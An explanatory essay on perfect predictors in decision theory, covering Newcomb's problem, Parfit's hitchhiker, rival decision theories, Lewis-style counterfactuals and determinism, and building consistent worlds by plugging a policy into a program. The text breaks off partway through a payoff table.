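# Counterfactuals for perfect predictors: building consistent worlds around a different agent

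## What is a perfect predictor, and what goes wrong when we imagine choosing differently?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose among the acts open to it. Some of its best-known puzzles involve a perfect predictor, which forecasts what the agent will do, acts on that forecast before the agent chooses, and is never wrong. To work out what the agent should do, we would normally compare what would happen under each act. This comparison is hard to set up when there is a perfect predictor, because some of the cases we want to compare contradict the puzzle's description.

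An agent here is anything that makes choices, whether a person or a computer program. Its input is what it sees or hears before choosing. Its policy is a rule that gives an act for every input it might receive, including inputs that never arrive. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the sky is grey has that policy on sunny days too. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "had she left earlier, she would have caught the train". Philosophers often read such claims in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) traces the idea of possible worlds back to Leibniz and applies it to prediction. There, each world contains a choice and a prediction, and an event such as "the agent picks one box" is the set of worlds in which the agent does so. A consistent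 world is a full description of agent, predictor and outcome that contains no contradiction and obeys the rules of the problem.

### Three problems

Newcomb's problem first appeared in print in Nozick (1969), *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An open box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts the million in the closed box if it predicts one-boxing and leaves it empty if it predicts two-boxing.

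| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for two-boxing is that the contents can no longer change, and in either column the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The argument for one-boxing is that people who take one box tend to leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both tend to leave with $1,000. Neal (2026) observes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that there is still no consensus after fifty-seven years of debate.

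*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) credits the transparent version to Gary Drescher. In it, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, will take that box alone. An agent who would do so sees the million and leaves with it, while one who would take both sees an empty box and can get at most $1,000. The rule for filling the box varies between statements of the problem. In Wolfgang Schwarz's version, a demon puts the million in if she has predicted that the participant will one-box, with no mention of what the participant sees. Under his rule, what a participant does on seeing an empty box affects whether the demon was right. Under the first rule it doesn't, because the predictor has only predicted what the agent will do on seeing a full box.

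The third problem comes from Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift into town in return for payment on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment but can foresee whether the hitchhiker will pay, and gives the lift only if so. Leong (2018), in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, assigns minus 1,000,000 to ending up in the desert and minus 50 to paying in town. A hitchhiker who reached town and kept the money would therefore lose nothing. Other versions set the fare at $100 or $1,000, but the amount matters little as long as it is small compared with the value of a life.

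Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying the driver and one-boxing in front of the transparent boxes are the same decision. In both, the agent receives something very valuable only if it would give up something small afterwards, and it already has the valuable thing when it chooses whether to do so. They add that many people still want to pay the driver but take both boxes. They suspect this is due to framing, because people vividly imagine dying in the desert in one story and leaving money behind in the other.

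### Four theories of choice

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) are the two established rivals. In Ahmed's informal summary, a rational agent under CDT does whatever she thinks will most effectively bring about her ends, while under EDT she does whatever she thinks is the best evidence of what she wants.

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The agent chooses the output that would lead to the best outcome, taking into account that a good predictor's forecast depends on the same function.

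Updateless decision theory (UDT) grew out of Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), where the agent is a program that receives one string of symbols and must return another. In its later form the agent follows the policy that is best as judged before any input comes in. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the quantity to be maximised as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

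where f is a policy, the sum runs over possible histories E, M(f, E) is the weight that a history has if the agent adopts f, and U(E) is its utility. The agent finds the best f once, and on receiving an input X it returns f(X).

In Newcomb's problem, followers of CDT take both boxes, while followers of EDT and FDT take one. The other two problems divide the theories differently. Once the agent can see the million, or the hitchhiker is safely in town, neither CDT nor EDT gives a reason to give anything up, so followers of both take the extra thousand and refuse to pay. A driver who can tell this in advance leaves such a hitchhiker in the desert. Followers of FDT take one box and pay. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* explains that an updateless agent also pays in the hitchhiker problem, because paying was already the best response to seeing the town before the agent got there, and arriving does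 not change the calculation.

### Two senses of "perfect"

Most of these verdicts concern predictors that are very accurate but not perfect. As far as the agent knows, Nozick's being has never erred, and the agent believes its next prediction will "almost certainly" be correct. Yudkowsky and Soares give both their predictor and their driver an accuracy of 99%. With predictors like these, all four cells of the table remain possible, though two are rare.

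We can then raise the accuracy to 100%, but this can mean two things. In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2015) calls a predictor infallible if it is "certainly actually correct", which concerns only the actual world. A predictor that writes "two boxes" for everyone and happens to meet only two-boxers is always right, but it would have been wrong if any of them had taken one box.

The stronger sense also covers choices the agent did not make. *Contingent Free Choice* (Fourny, 2019) attributes to Jean-Pierre Dupuy the idea of a prediction that is correct in all possible worlds, so that it would still have been correct if anything had been different. Let c(w) be the agent's choice in world w and p(w) the prediction in that world. A predictor is perfect in the weak sense if p(w) = c(w) where w is the actual world, and in the strong sense if p(w) = c(w) for every world under consideration.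 The trouble described below comes from the strong sense, which is what "perfect predictor" means throughout.

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2014) shows most clearly why this matters in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a two-boxer's choice was correctly predicted and she leaves with $1,000. If the prediction was right but could have been wrong, she would have left with $0 by taking one box. Suppose instead that a one-boxer leaves with the million. If the predictor would also have anticipated the other choice, she would have left with $1,000 by taking both boxes, not $1,001,000. Fourny and colleagues regard these as different assumptions that equally rational people bring to the problem. We cannot tell from a record of correct predictions which assumption is right, because the record contains only the choices people actually made. Ahmed argues that it is irrational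 to let infallibility make a difference to one's choice, and that the temptation to do so is a known cognitive illusion. But he uses the weak definition of infallibility, and whether the same holds for the strong one is a separate question.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a limiting case in which a predictor is perfect in the strong sense. The agent is deterministic, and the predictor builds a flawless model that always produces the same act as the agent. A different agent would have yielded a different model, and so a different and equally correct forecast. It is doubtful that such a predictor could exist. Neal argues that even nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the chooser's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and perhaps beyond any. *Perfect Predictor*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, mentions the uncertainty principle among the usual grounds for doubt and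 offers a substitute in which the agent is a program and the predictor has its source code and knows what input it will get. A machine fault could still make the forecast wrong, but the case is close enough to perfect prediction to make perfection a usable idealisation.

### Where the supposition breaks down

Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent took both boxes, a perfect predictor foresaw this, and the closed box was empty. What would have happened if the agent had taken only the closed box? If we change the choice and leave everything earlier as it was, the box is still empty and the agent gets nothing. But in that world the predictor still foresaw two-boxing, so it was wrong, which contradicts the problem's rule that the predictor is right in every world.

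The case for two-boxing compares the two cells within a column, but a perfect predictor rules out one cell in each column. A CDT agent makes the comparison anyway. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), it supposes that its actions can vary while all predictions about it stay fixed, even when the predictor has direct access to its decision process.

In Newcomb's problem, at least, there is an obvious way to avoid the contradiction, by letting the prediction change along with the choice. In the resulting world, the agent takes one box, the predictor foresaw it, and the box holds a million dollars. This world is consistent, but an earlier event is now different because a later one is, and philosophers dispute whether the prediction really would have been different.

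With transparent boxes, the same repair removes the situation we were asking about. The agent sees the million and wonders what would happen if it took both boxes. If the prediction stays fixed, the predictor has erred. If the prediction changes, the predictor never filled the box, and the agent is looking at an empty one. The same problem arises for the hitchhiker. Suppose the hitchhiker reaches town and refuses to pay. Either the driver predicted wrongly, or the driver foresaw the refusal and the hitchhiker is still in the desert, where the choice of whether to pay never comes up.

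Leong's diagnosis of the transparent case comes down to three assumptions that cannot all be true:

- A two-boxer sees the million.
- The million is there only if the predictor foresaw one-boxing in response to it.
- The predictor is perfect.

Any two of them are compatible with two-boxing. A two-boxer can see the million if the predictor makes mistakes or fills the box on some other principle. If the predictor is perfect and keeps to its rule, the two-boxer sees an empty box. If all three hold, the agent can only take one box. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Leong, 2019) concludes that, strictly speaking, it makes no sense to ask what this agent should do, since it must be a one-boxer.

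The expected value calculation fails at the same point. To evaluate two-boxing, EDT needs the expected payoff given that the box is full and the agent takes both. If the agent is certain that the predictor is perfect, this combination has probability zero, and an ordinary conditional probability would require dividing by zero. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal statement of EDT, the agent does not consider acts of probability zero. They conclude that EDT favours two-boxing here when the predictor is right 99% of the time, but that conclusion therefore does not carry over to a perfect predictor.

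If we reason about the impossible case anyway, we can prove any statement. Take a hitchhiker who never pays, and suppose that this refuser is in town. The driver is perfect, so the driver foresaw the refusal and gave no lift, so the refuser is not in town. Now we have both "the refuser is in town" and "the refuser is not in town". From the first it follows that either the refuser is in town or the refuser pays, because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its halves is. The second rules out the first half, so the refuser pays. The same steps prove that the refuser keeps the money, or any other statement. Logicians call this the principle of explosion, by which any statement follows from a contradiction.

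So "what would a refuser do in town?" seems to have no useful answer, because every answer can be proved. We can prove that the refuser ends with 0, minus 50 or minus 1,000,000, so we can't use these figures to rank policies. Possible worlds don't help either, because on David Lewis's account a counterfactual whose supposition holds in no possible world is automatically true, whatever its second half is. Refusing to pay a driver in a town is possible in itself. The contradiction arises only because the question assumes that the driver predicts perfectly, and, as Leong points out, the question seems meaningful again if the driver picks up refusers by mistake even 0.01% of the time.

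The problem also affects the driver, who has to predict what the hitchhiker would do in town before deciding whether to go there. If the hitchhiker is a refuser, the driver's perfect accuracy makes that situation impossible, so it is unclear what the driver is predicting. Leong answers that the driver predicts how the hitchhiker would respond to an input representing the town. Even a refuser can receive that input.

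## If you had chosen differently, would the prediction have been different?

In the earlier example, a woman takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem and finds $1,000,000. Taking both boxes would have given her $1,001,000 if the prediction had stayed the same, but $1,000 if it had changed with her choice.

These figures come from two readings of "if she had taken both boxes". On the standard reading, we hold the past fixed and change only the choice and what comes after it. On the backtracking reading, we change the past so that it leads to her taking both boxes. People use both readings in ordinary talk. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, borrows an example about Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so it seems that if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after such a quarrel, so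 if he asked today, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him as usual.

Lewis thinks either conclusion can be true, though not both at once, because counterfactuals are vague and the context settles what we hold fixed. He takes the standard reading as the default. Speakers backtrack only when prompted, often by words like "would have to have been", and they soon return to the standard reading. If we go on to ask whether Jim loses anything through his pride, we are inclined to say that he doesn't, since Jack would have refused anyway.

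### Expected values on the two readings

Many formulations of CDT use counterfactuals to work out how good an option is. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, sets out a well-known one, on which the utility of an option x is

U(x) = Σ Pr(x □→ o) · D(o).

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. D(o) is the desirability of outcome o, and Pr(x □→ o) is the agent's probability that o would occur if she chose x. The formula can be used with either reading of the arrow.

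On the standard reading, the contents of the closed box do not depend on the choice. If p is the probability that the box is full, the two options are worth:

- one box: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000, whatever p is. On the backtracking reading, with a perfect predictor, taking one box would bring $1,000,000 and taking both would bring $1,000. One-boxing is better by $999,000 on that reading, so the same formula yields opposite recommendations depending on how we read the conditional.

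The value of p can change while the agent deliberates. If she is certain that the predictor is right, she should be exactly as confident that the box is full as she is that she will take one box. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) describes how an agent grows more pessimistic about the million as she leans further towards two-boxing. She expects less from both options, but the gap between them stays at $1,000. Once she is sure that she will take both boxes, she expects $1,000 and believes that taking one box would have brought her nothing.

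Fusco develops a further technical worry, about keeping the two kinds of expected value distinct, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*. If the agent takes one box, then "if I took one box, it would be full" is true exactly when the box is full. So conditional on her taking one box, her credence in this counterfactual equals her credence that the box is full, which is the figure EDT uses. A causal decision theorist who works with counterfactuals therefore has to say whether to use the agent's credences from before or after she learns what she does.

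### Lewis's ordering of worlds

Lewis explains the standard reading by comparing possible worlds. Roughly, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if some world where A and C both hold is more similar to ours than any world where A holds and C doesn't. To work out which similarities count, Lewis uses an example in which Richard Nixon, at some moment t, does not press a button that would start a nuclear war. He assumes determinism, so two worlds that obey the same laws are either exactly alike at all times or never exactly alike. He then compares four kinds of world in which Nixon does press the button.

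| | Before t | After t | Breaches of our laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | Same as ours until just before t | Nuclear war | One small one, such as a few extra neurons firing |
| w2 | Different all the way back | The laws run their course | None |
| w3 | Same as ours until just before t | The signal dies in the wire, but traces of the button-pressing remain | Two small ones |
| w4 | Same as ours until just before t | No war, and every trace vanishes | A small one, then a vast and varied one |

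Most of us would say that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a war, so w1 has to come out as the closest. Lewis gets this result with four priorities, in descending order:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Make the region of perfect match with our world as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters we care about.

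World w4 fails on the first priority and w2 on the second. World w3 loses to w1 on the third, because it needs an extra violation and gains only approximate similarity from it. Lewis calls the violations "miracles", meaning only that they break the laws of our world. They don't break the laws of the world where they happen, since a law has no exceptions in its own world.

We can apply the same ordering to the woman who took one box. The closest world where she takes both matches ours exactly until just before her choice, when a tiny miracle in her brain changes her decision. The box is already full, so she leaves with $1,001,000 and the predictor is wrong. In another world, the miracle comes earlier and the predictor foresees two-boxing. If the predictor made its forecast yesterday, that world differs from ours for an extra day, so it ranks lower on the second priority.

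Lewis rejects an analysis that holds the past fixed by definition, partly because it rules out time travel and precognition in advance. So even on the standard reading, the past might depend on the choice if the predictor literally saw the future. A predictor that works from interviews or brain scans gives no reason to make that exception.

Others doubt that the ordering gives the standard reading even in everyday cases. In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Elga argues that when thermodynamically irreversible processes are involved, Lewis's analysis often fails to yield an asymmetry in which later events depend on earlier ones but not the reverse. A two-boxer could accept this and still insist on holding the past fixed, but would lose Lewis's explanation of why we should.

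### Should the predictor's accuracy come first?

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, used the standard reading to defend two-boxing before Lewis published his ordering. They start from the idea that a person facing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. In Newcomb's problem, they say, the agent knows for sure that taking both boxes would bring her $1,000 more than taking one. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, report that Gibbard and Harper hold that this argument works just as well when the predictor is perfect.

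*Two-boxing is irrational* spells out what this commits Gibbard and Harper to. Before she chooses, the agent might say "if I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it" and also "if I took both, the predictor would have foreseen it". For Gibbard and Harper, the statement about the choice she doesn't make is false. If she takes one box, it is false that the predictor would have foreseen her taking both. This is consistent with their calling the predictor "infallible", because they mean only that it is perfect in the weak sense. Their argument does not carry over to a predictor that is perfect in the strong sense, because then no world is available in which she takes both boxes and finds the million.

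Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, describes a different ordering of worlds, in which the predictor's being right matters more than a long stretch of perfect match with our world. In the closest world where the one-boxer takes both boxes, the predictor then foresaw this and left the closed box empty. Viger and colleagues side with Horgan and use his dilemma against Lewis. If the tiny miracle that changes the choice doesn't affect the predictor, the forecast is wrong, contradicting the stipulated accuracy. If it does affect the predictor, the closed box is empty.

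The strength of this dilemma depends on the predictor. If its stipulated accuracy is 99%, a two-boxer can reply that the imagined case is one of the rare errors, or that an error in an imagined world doesn't lower the success rate in the actual one. Neither reply is available if the predictor is perfect in the strong sense.

Viger and colleagues also give a positive argument for backtracking. A person's psychology leads both to her choice and, through the predictor, to the contents of the box. They compare her with a friend who steps in at the last minute and whom the predictor never interviewed. The friend should take both boxes, because nothing connects her choice to the prediction. The standard argument for two-boxing treats the two women alike, so Viger and colleagues think it leaves something out. They add that a last-instant miracle would make a committed one-boxer act against her psychological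 history, and so irrationally. That complaint is partly about whom we are imagining, and we could respond to it by imagining an agent who was different all along instead of the same agent acting out of character. A two-boxer can grant that the choice and the prediction have a common cause, but will answer that nothing the woman does now can affect that cause.

Perhaps the dispute over readings doesn't matter, because a counterfactual can be true without being a good guide to action. Michael Dummett held something like this view. In his version, the closed box may contain $10,000. He grants that once he has taken one box, the rules of English may entitle him to say that he would have got $11,000 by taking both. But he thinks that before choosing, he would be a fool to ignore how likely he is to get only $1,000 if he takes both.

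*Two-boxing is irrational* turns this into an argument from a principle about aims. If we can only state an aim with a "would", we can act on it only when it and our beliefs together give us an aim that we can state without one. Suppose I want to make more money from a deal than my rival would have made in my place, and I believe he would have made a million. This gives me the plain aim of making more than a million, so I have a reason to turn down an easy $900,000. A committed two-boxer wants more than she would get by taking one box. She believes the closed box is empty, so her plain aim is to get more than nothing. But all her evidence is that one-boxers find a million, so she must accept that she will get more than nothing if she takes one box. The plain aim therefore gives her no reason to take both.

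A two-boxer can reject the principle, and Lewis openly relies on counterfactuals in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*. He writes that one-boxers are convinced by "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", while two-boxers are convinced by "if I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand". He answers the taunt that two-boxers end up poor by saying that they never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to be had by the time they chose. He does not think this reply should move a one-boxer, and he regretfully calls the result a standoff.

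Both camps tend to assume that the one-boxer wins if the backtracking counterfactuals are true, but John Martin Fischer denied it. He claimed that a two-boxer can accept that the predictor would have foreseen the other choice and still argue from dominance, since two boxes hold $1,000 more than one whatever is in the closed box. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, called the argument ingenious but rejected it. According to Viger and colleagues, Fischer answered in 2001 that the actual past constrains what we are free to do. On this view, an agent whose box is full should compare only the acts open to her given that it is full. Even if the box would have been empty had she taken both, she cannot reach that world.

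Viger and colleagues object that this still treats the choice and the prediction as independent. A more basic problem is that if the predictor is perfect and the box is full, taking one box is the only choice that fits the actual past without making the predictor wrong. Fischer's agent then has no other choice to compare it with.

### Does infallibility make a difference?

Some people would take both boxes against a predictor that is right 99% of the time but only one box against a predictor that cannot be wrong. Neither EDT nor CDT supports this switch. Let q be the predictor's accuracy, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. EDT values one box at q × $1,000,000 and both boxes at (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. These are equal when q is 0.5005, so EDT recommends one box whenever q is above that, which is barely better than a coin toss. On the standard reading, CDT recommends both boxes at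 every value of q.

Papers on the limiting case of perfect prediction include Hubin and Ross's *Newcomb's perfect predictor* (1985) and Sobel's *Infallible predictors* (1988). Ahmed's *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* rejects the view that one-boxing is rational only when prediction is perfect. The arithmetic supports him for the weak sense of perfection, because going from 99.9% to 100% in that sense removes only a small chance of error, which should change expected value only slightly.

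Viger and colleagues also see no jump at 100% accuracy, although they are one-boxers. They begin with a perfect predictor, where nobody can leave with $1,001,000, and argue that a very good predictor differs from it only in rare errors. They care about why the predictor is right. They would take both boxes if it had merely been lucky, but only one if it were sensitive to whatever causes people to choose as they do, regardless of its exact accuracy.

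Fusco quotes Robert Stalnaker's first reaction to Newcomb's problem, which was that nearly everyone would obviously take both boxes, so a predictor could be right about 90% of the time by predicting two-boxing for everybody. Fusco rules out such a predictor by requiring that the agent be confident that the prediction is correct given each act she might perform, even those she is unlikely to perform.

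Even this requirement concerns only the agent's confidence. By stipulation, a predictor that is perfect in the strong sense would have foreseen the other choice, so CDT's own formula favours taking one box. A causal decision theorist who wants to take both boxes must either reject the stipulation or defend something like Fischer's view. Ahmed's continuity argument doesn't help here, because the change from the weak sense to the strong one is not a small increase in accuracy.

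### Determinism as a perfect predictor

The laws of nature may already serve as such a predictor. If determinism is true, the laws and the state of the world in the distant past together entail everything anyone will ever do. In that case, if someone had chosen differently, either a law would have failed or the past would have been different.

In *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, Dorr (2016) presents the problem as an argument from three premises. Suppose an ordinary person in a deterministic world does not blink at a certain moment.

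- Past: if he had blinked, the distant past would have been just as it was.
- Laws: if he had blinked, the laws of nature would still have been true.
- Closure: if several things would have been true had he blinked, then whatever they jointly entail would have been true as well.

The past and the laws together entail every truth, including that he doesn't blink. So if he had blinked, he would not have blinked. Dorr calls the general conclusion Triviality.

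We could accept Triviality and say that counterfactuals make no sense in a deterministic world. Dorr replies that we have no trouble with them when we think about dominoes or billiard balls, whether or not we suppose their laws are deterministic. We could also deny Closure, but the known reasons for doubting it involve either impossible suppositions, such as "if I were a poached egg", or infinitely many premises. This argument supposes only an extra blink, which is possible, and needs only finitely many premises. The remaining options are to deny that the laws would still have held or to deny that the past would have been the same. Lewis takes the first option, since his closest worlds contain a small miracle, and Dorr takes the second.

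In *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, Schwarz discusses one of Dorr's cases against miracles. A man called Frank has devoted his life to defending L, a true deterministic theory, and he would hate to have devoted it to a falsehood. He would like to donate $1,000 to charity, and he could, but he is fairly sure that he won't. According to Lewis, if Frank donated, one of the actual laws would be broken and L would be false, so Frank would have spent his life defending a mistake. Under CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals, this counts against donating, and he should keep his money.

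Schwarz points out that Dorr's own view has a similar problem. Suppose Frank has instead devoted his life to a true and very detailed hypothesis about the distant past. According to Dorr, if Frank donated the money, the past would have been different and the hypothesis would have been false. Schwarz admits this version is more far-fetched, but the advice is just as bad.

For some predictors, choosing between Lewis's and Dorr's accounts of counterfactuals also settles what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the laws guarantee the predictor's accuracy, so that it predicts correctly in any world that contains it and obeys those laws. If we follow Dorr and keep the laws but let the past vary, the predictor would have foreseen the other choice, and CDT's formula favours taking one box. If we follow Lewis and allow a small miracle between the prediction and the choice, the miracle makes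 the predictor wrong, and the formula favours taking both.

Gallow wants to keep both the laws and the past. On his account, causal counterfactuals hold fixed whatever the supposed event does not causally influence. My choice doesn't influence the laws, so no law would have been violated if I had chosen differently. Nor does it influence the initial conditions of the universe, so those would have been the same. Gallow accepts both claims but avoids Triviality by denying Closure, so we can't combine them to conclude that my choice would have been the same.

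This keeps two claims that most people find obvious, but it means we can't find all the facts about what would have happened by looking at one world. No possible world has the same initial conditions, no violation of law and a different choice. So Gallow's counterfactuals can each be true even if no consistent world makes all of them true.

### Bets on the laws and the past

Gallow wants to protect CDT from a series of bets that Ahmed devised. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy has a proposition P written on a slip of paper in his pocket and offers Suzie a choice between two bets.

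| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

P is the proposition that the past determines Suzie to take Bet 2. If she believes in determinism, she knows that P is true if she takes Bet 2, and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. But she cannot affect the past, and Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether P is true or false. So under CDT, she should take Bet 1, which is certain to lose, even though Bet 2 is certain to win. As in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, CDT's comparison relies on combinations that can never occur, such as taking Bet 1 when P is true.

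Gallow adapts two more of Ahmed's bets to test Lewis's and Dorr's views separately. In one, you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever violates them. Bet a pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet b pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. It seems obvious that you should take a. But suppose you accept Lewis's view that a different choice would have involved a miracle. If you take a, you get $10 and believe that b would have paid $11. If you take b, you get $1 and believe that a would have paid nothing. Bet b looks better by $1 whichever you take, so according to CDT you should take it.

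The other bet has the same payoffs, but they depend on whether the initial conditions of the universe were c, and you are certain that they were. This time Dorr's view leads to the bad advice, by the same calculation, because on that view a different choice would have meant different initial conditions. On Gallow's semantics, neither the laws nor the initial conditions depend on your choice, so CDT recommends bet a both times.

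Elga (2022) proves in *Confession of a Causal Decision Theorist* that the conflict is much more general. Let D be a deterministic theory that you believe with high confidence. In the first problem, raising your hand wins a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false. It seems you should raise your hand.

The second problem is a version of Newcomb's problem. Let H be the proposition that the initial conditions were of the kind that, given D, lead you to raise your hand. Raising it gets you a million dollars if H is true and nothing otherwise. Keeping it down gets you a thousand dollars more than raising it, whether or not H is true. H is about the past, so a causal decision theorist should keep her hand down.

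The proof, as Fusco restates it, uses the probabilities of D and H on the supposition of each act:

| | D and H | D, not H | H, not D | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing you raise your hand | a | 0 | b | c |
| Supposing you keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

Each row adds up to 1. Two entries are zero because D and H together entail that you raise your hand, while D without H entails that you don't. Elga assumes that supposing an act gives these impossible combinations zero probability, and that all the other entries are positive.

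Raising your hand is better in the first problem only if a > e + f. In the second problem, write m for the million and t for the thousand. Keeping your hand down is better only if

m(a + b) < (m + t)e + t(d + f).

Since d + e + f = 1, this simplifies to a + b − e < t/m. The argument for taking the extra money is supposed to hold however small t is compared with m, so a + b cannot exceed e. Combining the two results gives e ≥ a + b > e + f + b, so f + b would have to be negative, which is impossible because f and b are both positive.

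If you stay confident in D whichever act you suppose, you must think H likely when you suppose you raise your hand and unlikely when you suppose you keep it down. But the case for the extra thousand requires H to be equally likely on both suppositions.

Fusco accepts the proof but denies that it refutes CDT. The proof assumes that the agent evaluates both problems with the same probabilities. But a causal decision theorist's view of her options depends on what she expects to do, and that expectation changes as she deliberates. Fusco uses Brian Skyrms's theory of deliberation, in which the agent becomes more confident that she will perform the better-looking act, updates her beliefs about the prediction, and evaluates her options again until her beliefs stop changing.

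In Fusco's example, you live in Hoboken and can take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted you would go. You start 75% confident that you will stay, so the expected value of staying is $7.50 and that of going is $3.75. You therefore lean towards staying, which makes you more confident that the money is in Hoboken, and you end up staying.

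In another problem, a different predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she predicted that you would stay, and $5 is waiting for you in Secaucus regardless. This is a Newcomb problem, and going is better by $5 whatever you believe about the bank account. So you go, and on the way you become more confident that the $20 isn't there. You started with the same probabilities in both problems, but by the time you acted, your probabilities in the two problems were different. According to Fusco, Elga has shown that no single set of final probabilities supports both choices, but an objection to CDT would need to show that no single set of starting probabilities does.

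Fusco replies that facing both predictors at once is a third problem with its own payoffs. Staying is worth $30 if they predicted it and nothing if they didn't. Going is worth $25 if they predicted that you would stay and $20 if they predicted that you would go. Neither option is better in both cases, so CDT isn't committed to either. If you start out 75% confident that they predicted you would stay, going has an expected value of $23.75 and staying $22.50.

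On this reply, the outcome depends heavily on the agent's initial beliefs. In the first New Jersey problem, someone who begins more than 40% confident of going to Secaucus will end up there with $15, while the person in the example settles for $10. Fusco prefers a variant of Skyrms's theory in which the agent may move through beliefs that make her prospects look worse if they eventually lead to a better result.

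Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren revise CDT in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2021) and *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2023). They keep the idea that deliberation is about what would happen if one acted in various ways, but count only some counterfactuals as relevant to it. James Joyce, according to Gallow, denies that the bets on a miracle and on the past are genuine decisions. Dorr doubts that we can trust our judgements about these bets, because any situation in which someone could plausibly face one would be so outlandish. But if outlandishness is a reason for distrust, we should equally distrust our judgements about perfect predictors, including the judgement that one should take both boxes.

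## How is a consistent world built around a different agent?

Lewis and Dorr both start with the actual agent and ask what would have to be different for her to make another choice. We can also start with an agent who normally makes that other choice and work out what world she would live in. The construction has five steps.

1. Describe the world of the problem with the agent left out. The boxes, the money and the predictor's rule stay in.
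2. Take out every other process that computes the agent's choice, such as a model of the agent that the predictor runs.
3. Pick one policy and put it into all the gaps.
4. Run the world forward from the beginning under its ordinary rules.
5. Read off the agent's payoff.

We then repeat the last three steps for every other policy and choose the one with the highest payoff. It is often hard to tell which processes compute the agent's choice, but in the standard puzzles we can usually tell from the description of the predictor.

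After step 2 we have a description with gaps, which becomes a complete world only when we supply a policy. Mathematically, it is a function W that takes a policy π and returns a world W(π). If U gives the value of each world to the agent, the best policy is

π* = argmax U(W(π)),

where "argmax" picks out the policy that makes the expression as large as possible. If we are unsure which of several descriptions is correct, we give each description Wᵢ a probability pᵢ and maximise Σ pᵢ · U(Wᵢ(π)) instead.

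The same policy fills every gap, so the prediction and the choice agree as long as the policy receives the same input in both places. The predictor is therefore perfectly accurate by construction, whichever policy we try.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai wrote decision problems as short Python programs that call the agent as a subroutine. Newcomb's problem takes only a few lines:

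```
def world(agent):
    prediction = agent("two boxes, one closed")
    closed_box = 1000000 if prediction == "one" else 0
    choice = agent("two boxes, one closed")
    if choice == "one":
        return closed_box
    return closed_box + 1000
```

The word "agent" marks where we supply a policy. The program calls this policy twice, first inside the predictor and then in front of the boxes. If the policy is to take one box, the prediction is "one", the closed box holds the million, and the program returns 1,000,000. If the policy is to take both, the program returns 1,000. No policy that always gives the same answer to the same input makes the program return 1,001,000 or 0.

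CDT's comparison needs a different program, one that takes the prediction and the choice as separate arguments, so that all four payoffs are possible. A two-boxer may accept that the program above correctly describes which agents get rich, but deny that it settles what an agent should do, because the first call is over by the time the agent chooses. The construction shows what a perfect predictor would have done with each kind of agent, which doesn't refute this position. Concluding that an agent should choose on that basis requires a further argument.

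The program uses only the agent's answers, not the reasoning behind them. This matters for the complaint that Newcomb's problem merely rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some problems do reward irrationality. They imagine a predictor that rewards only agents who follow the rule of picking the alphabetically first act. We can't write that payoff as a function of the policy alone, since two agents with the same policy could receive different amounts. But in Newcomb's problem, anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever her reasons.

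With transparent boxes, the agent can receive either of two inputs, so there are four policies. The predictor calls the agent with the input "full" and fills the second box if the answer is "one". The agent then receives the input that matches the box.

| Act on seeing it full | Act on seeing it empty | Second box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one | Takes one | Full | $1,000,000 |
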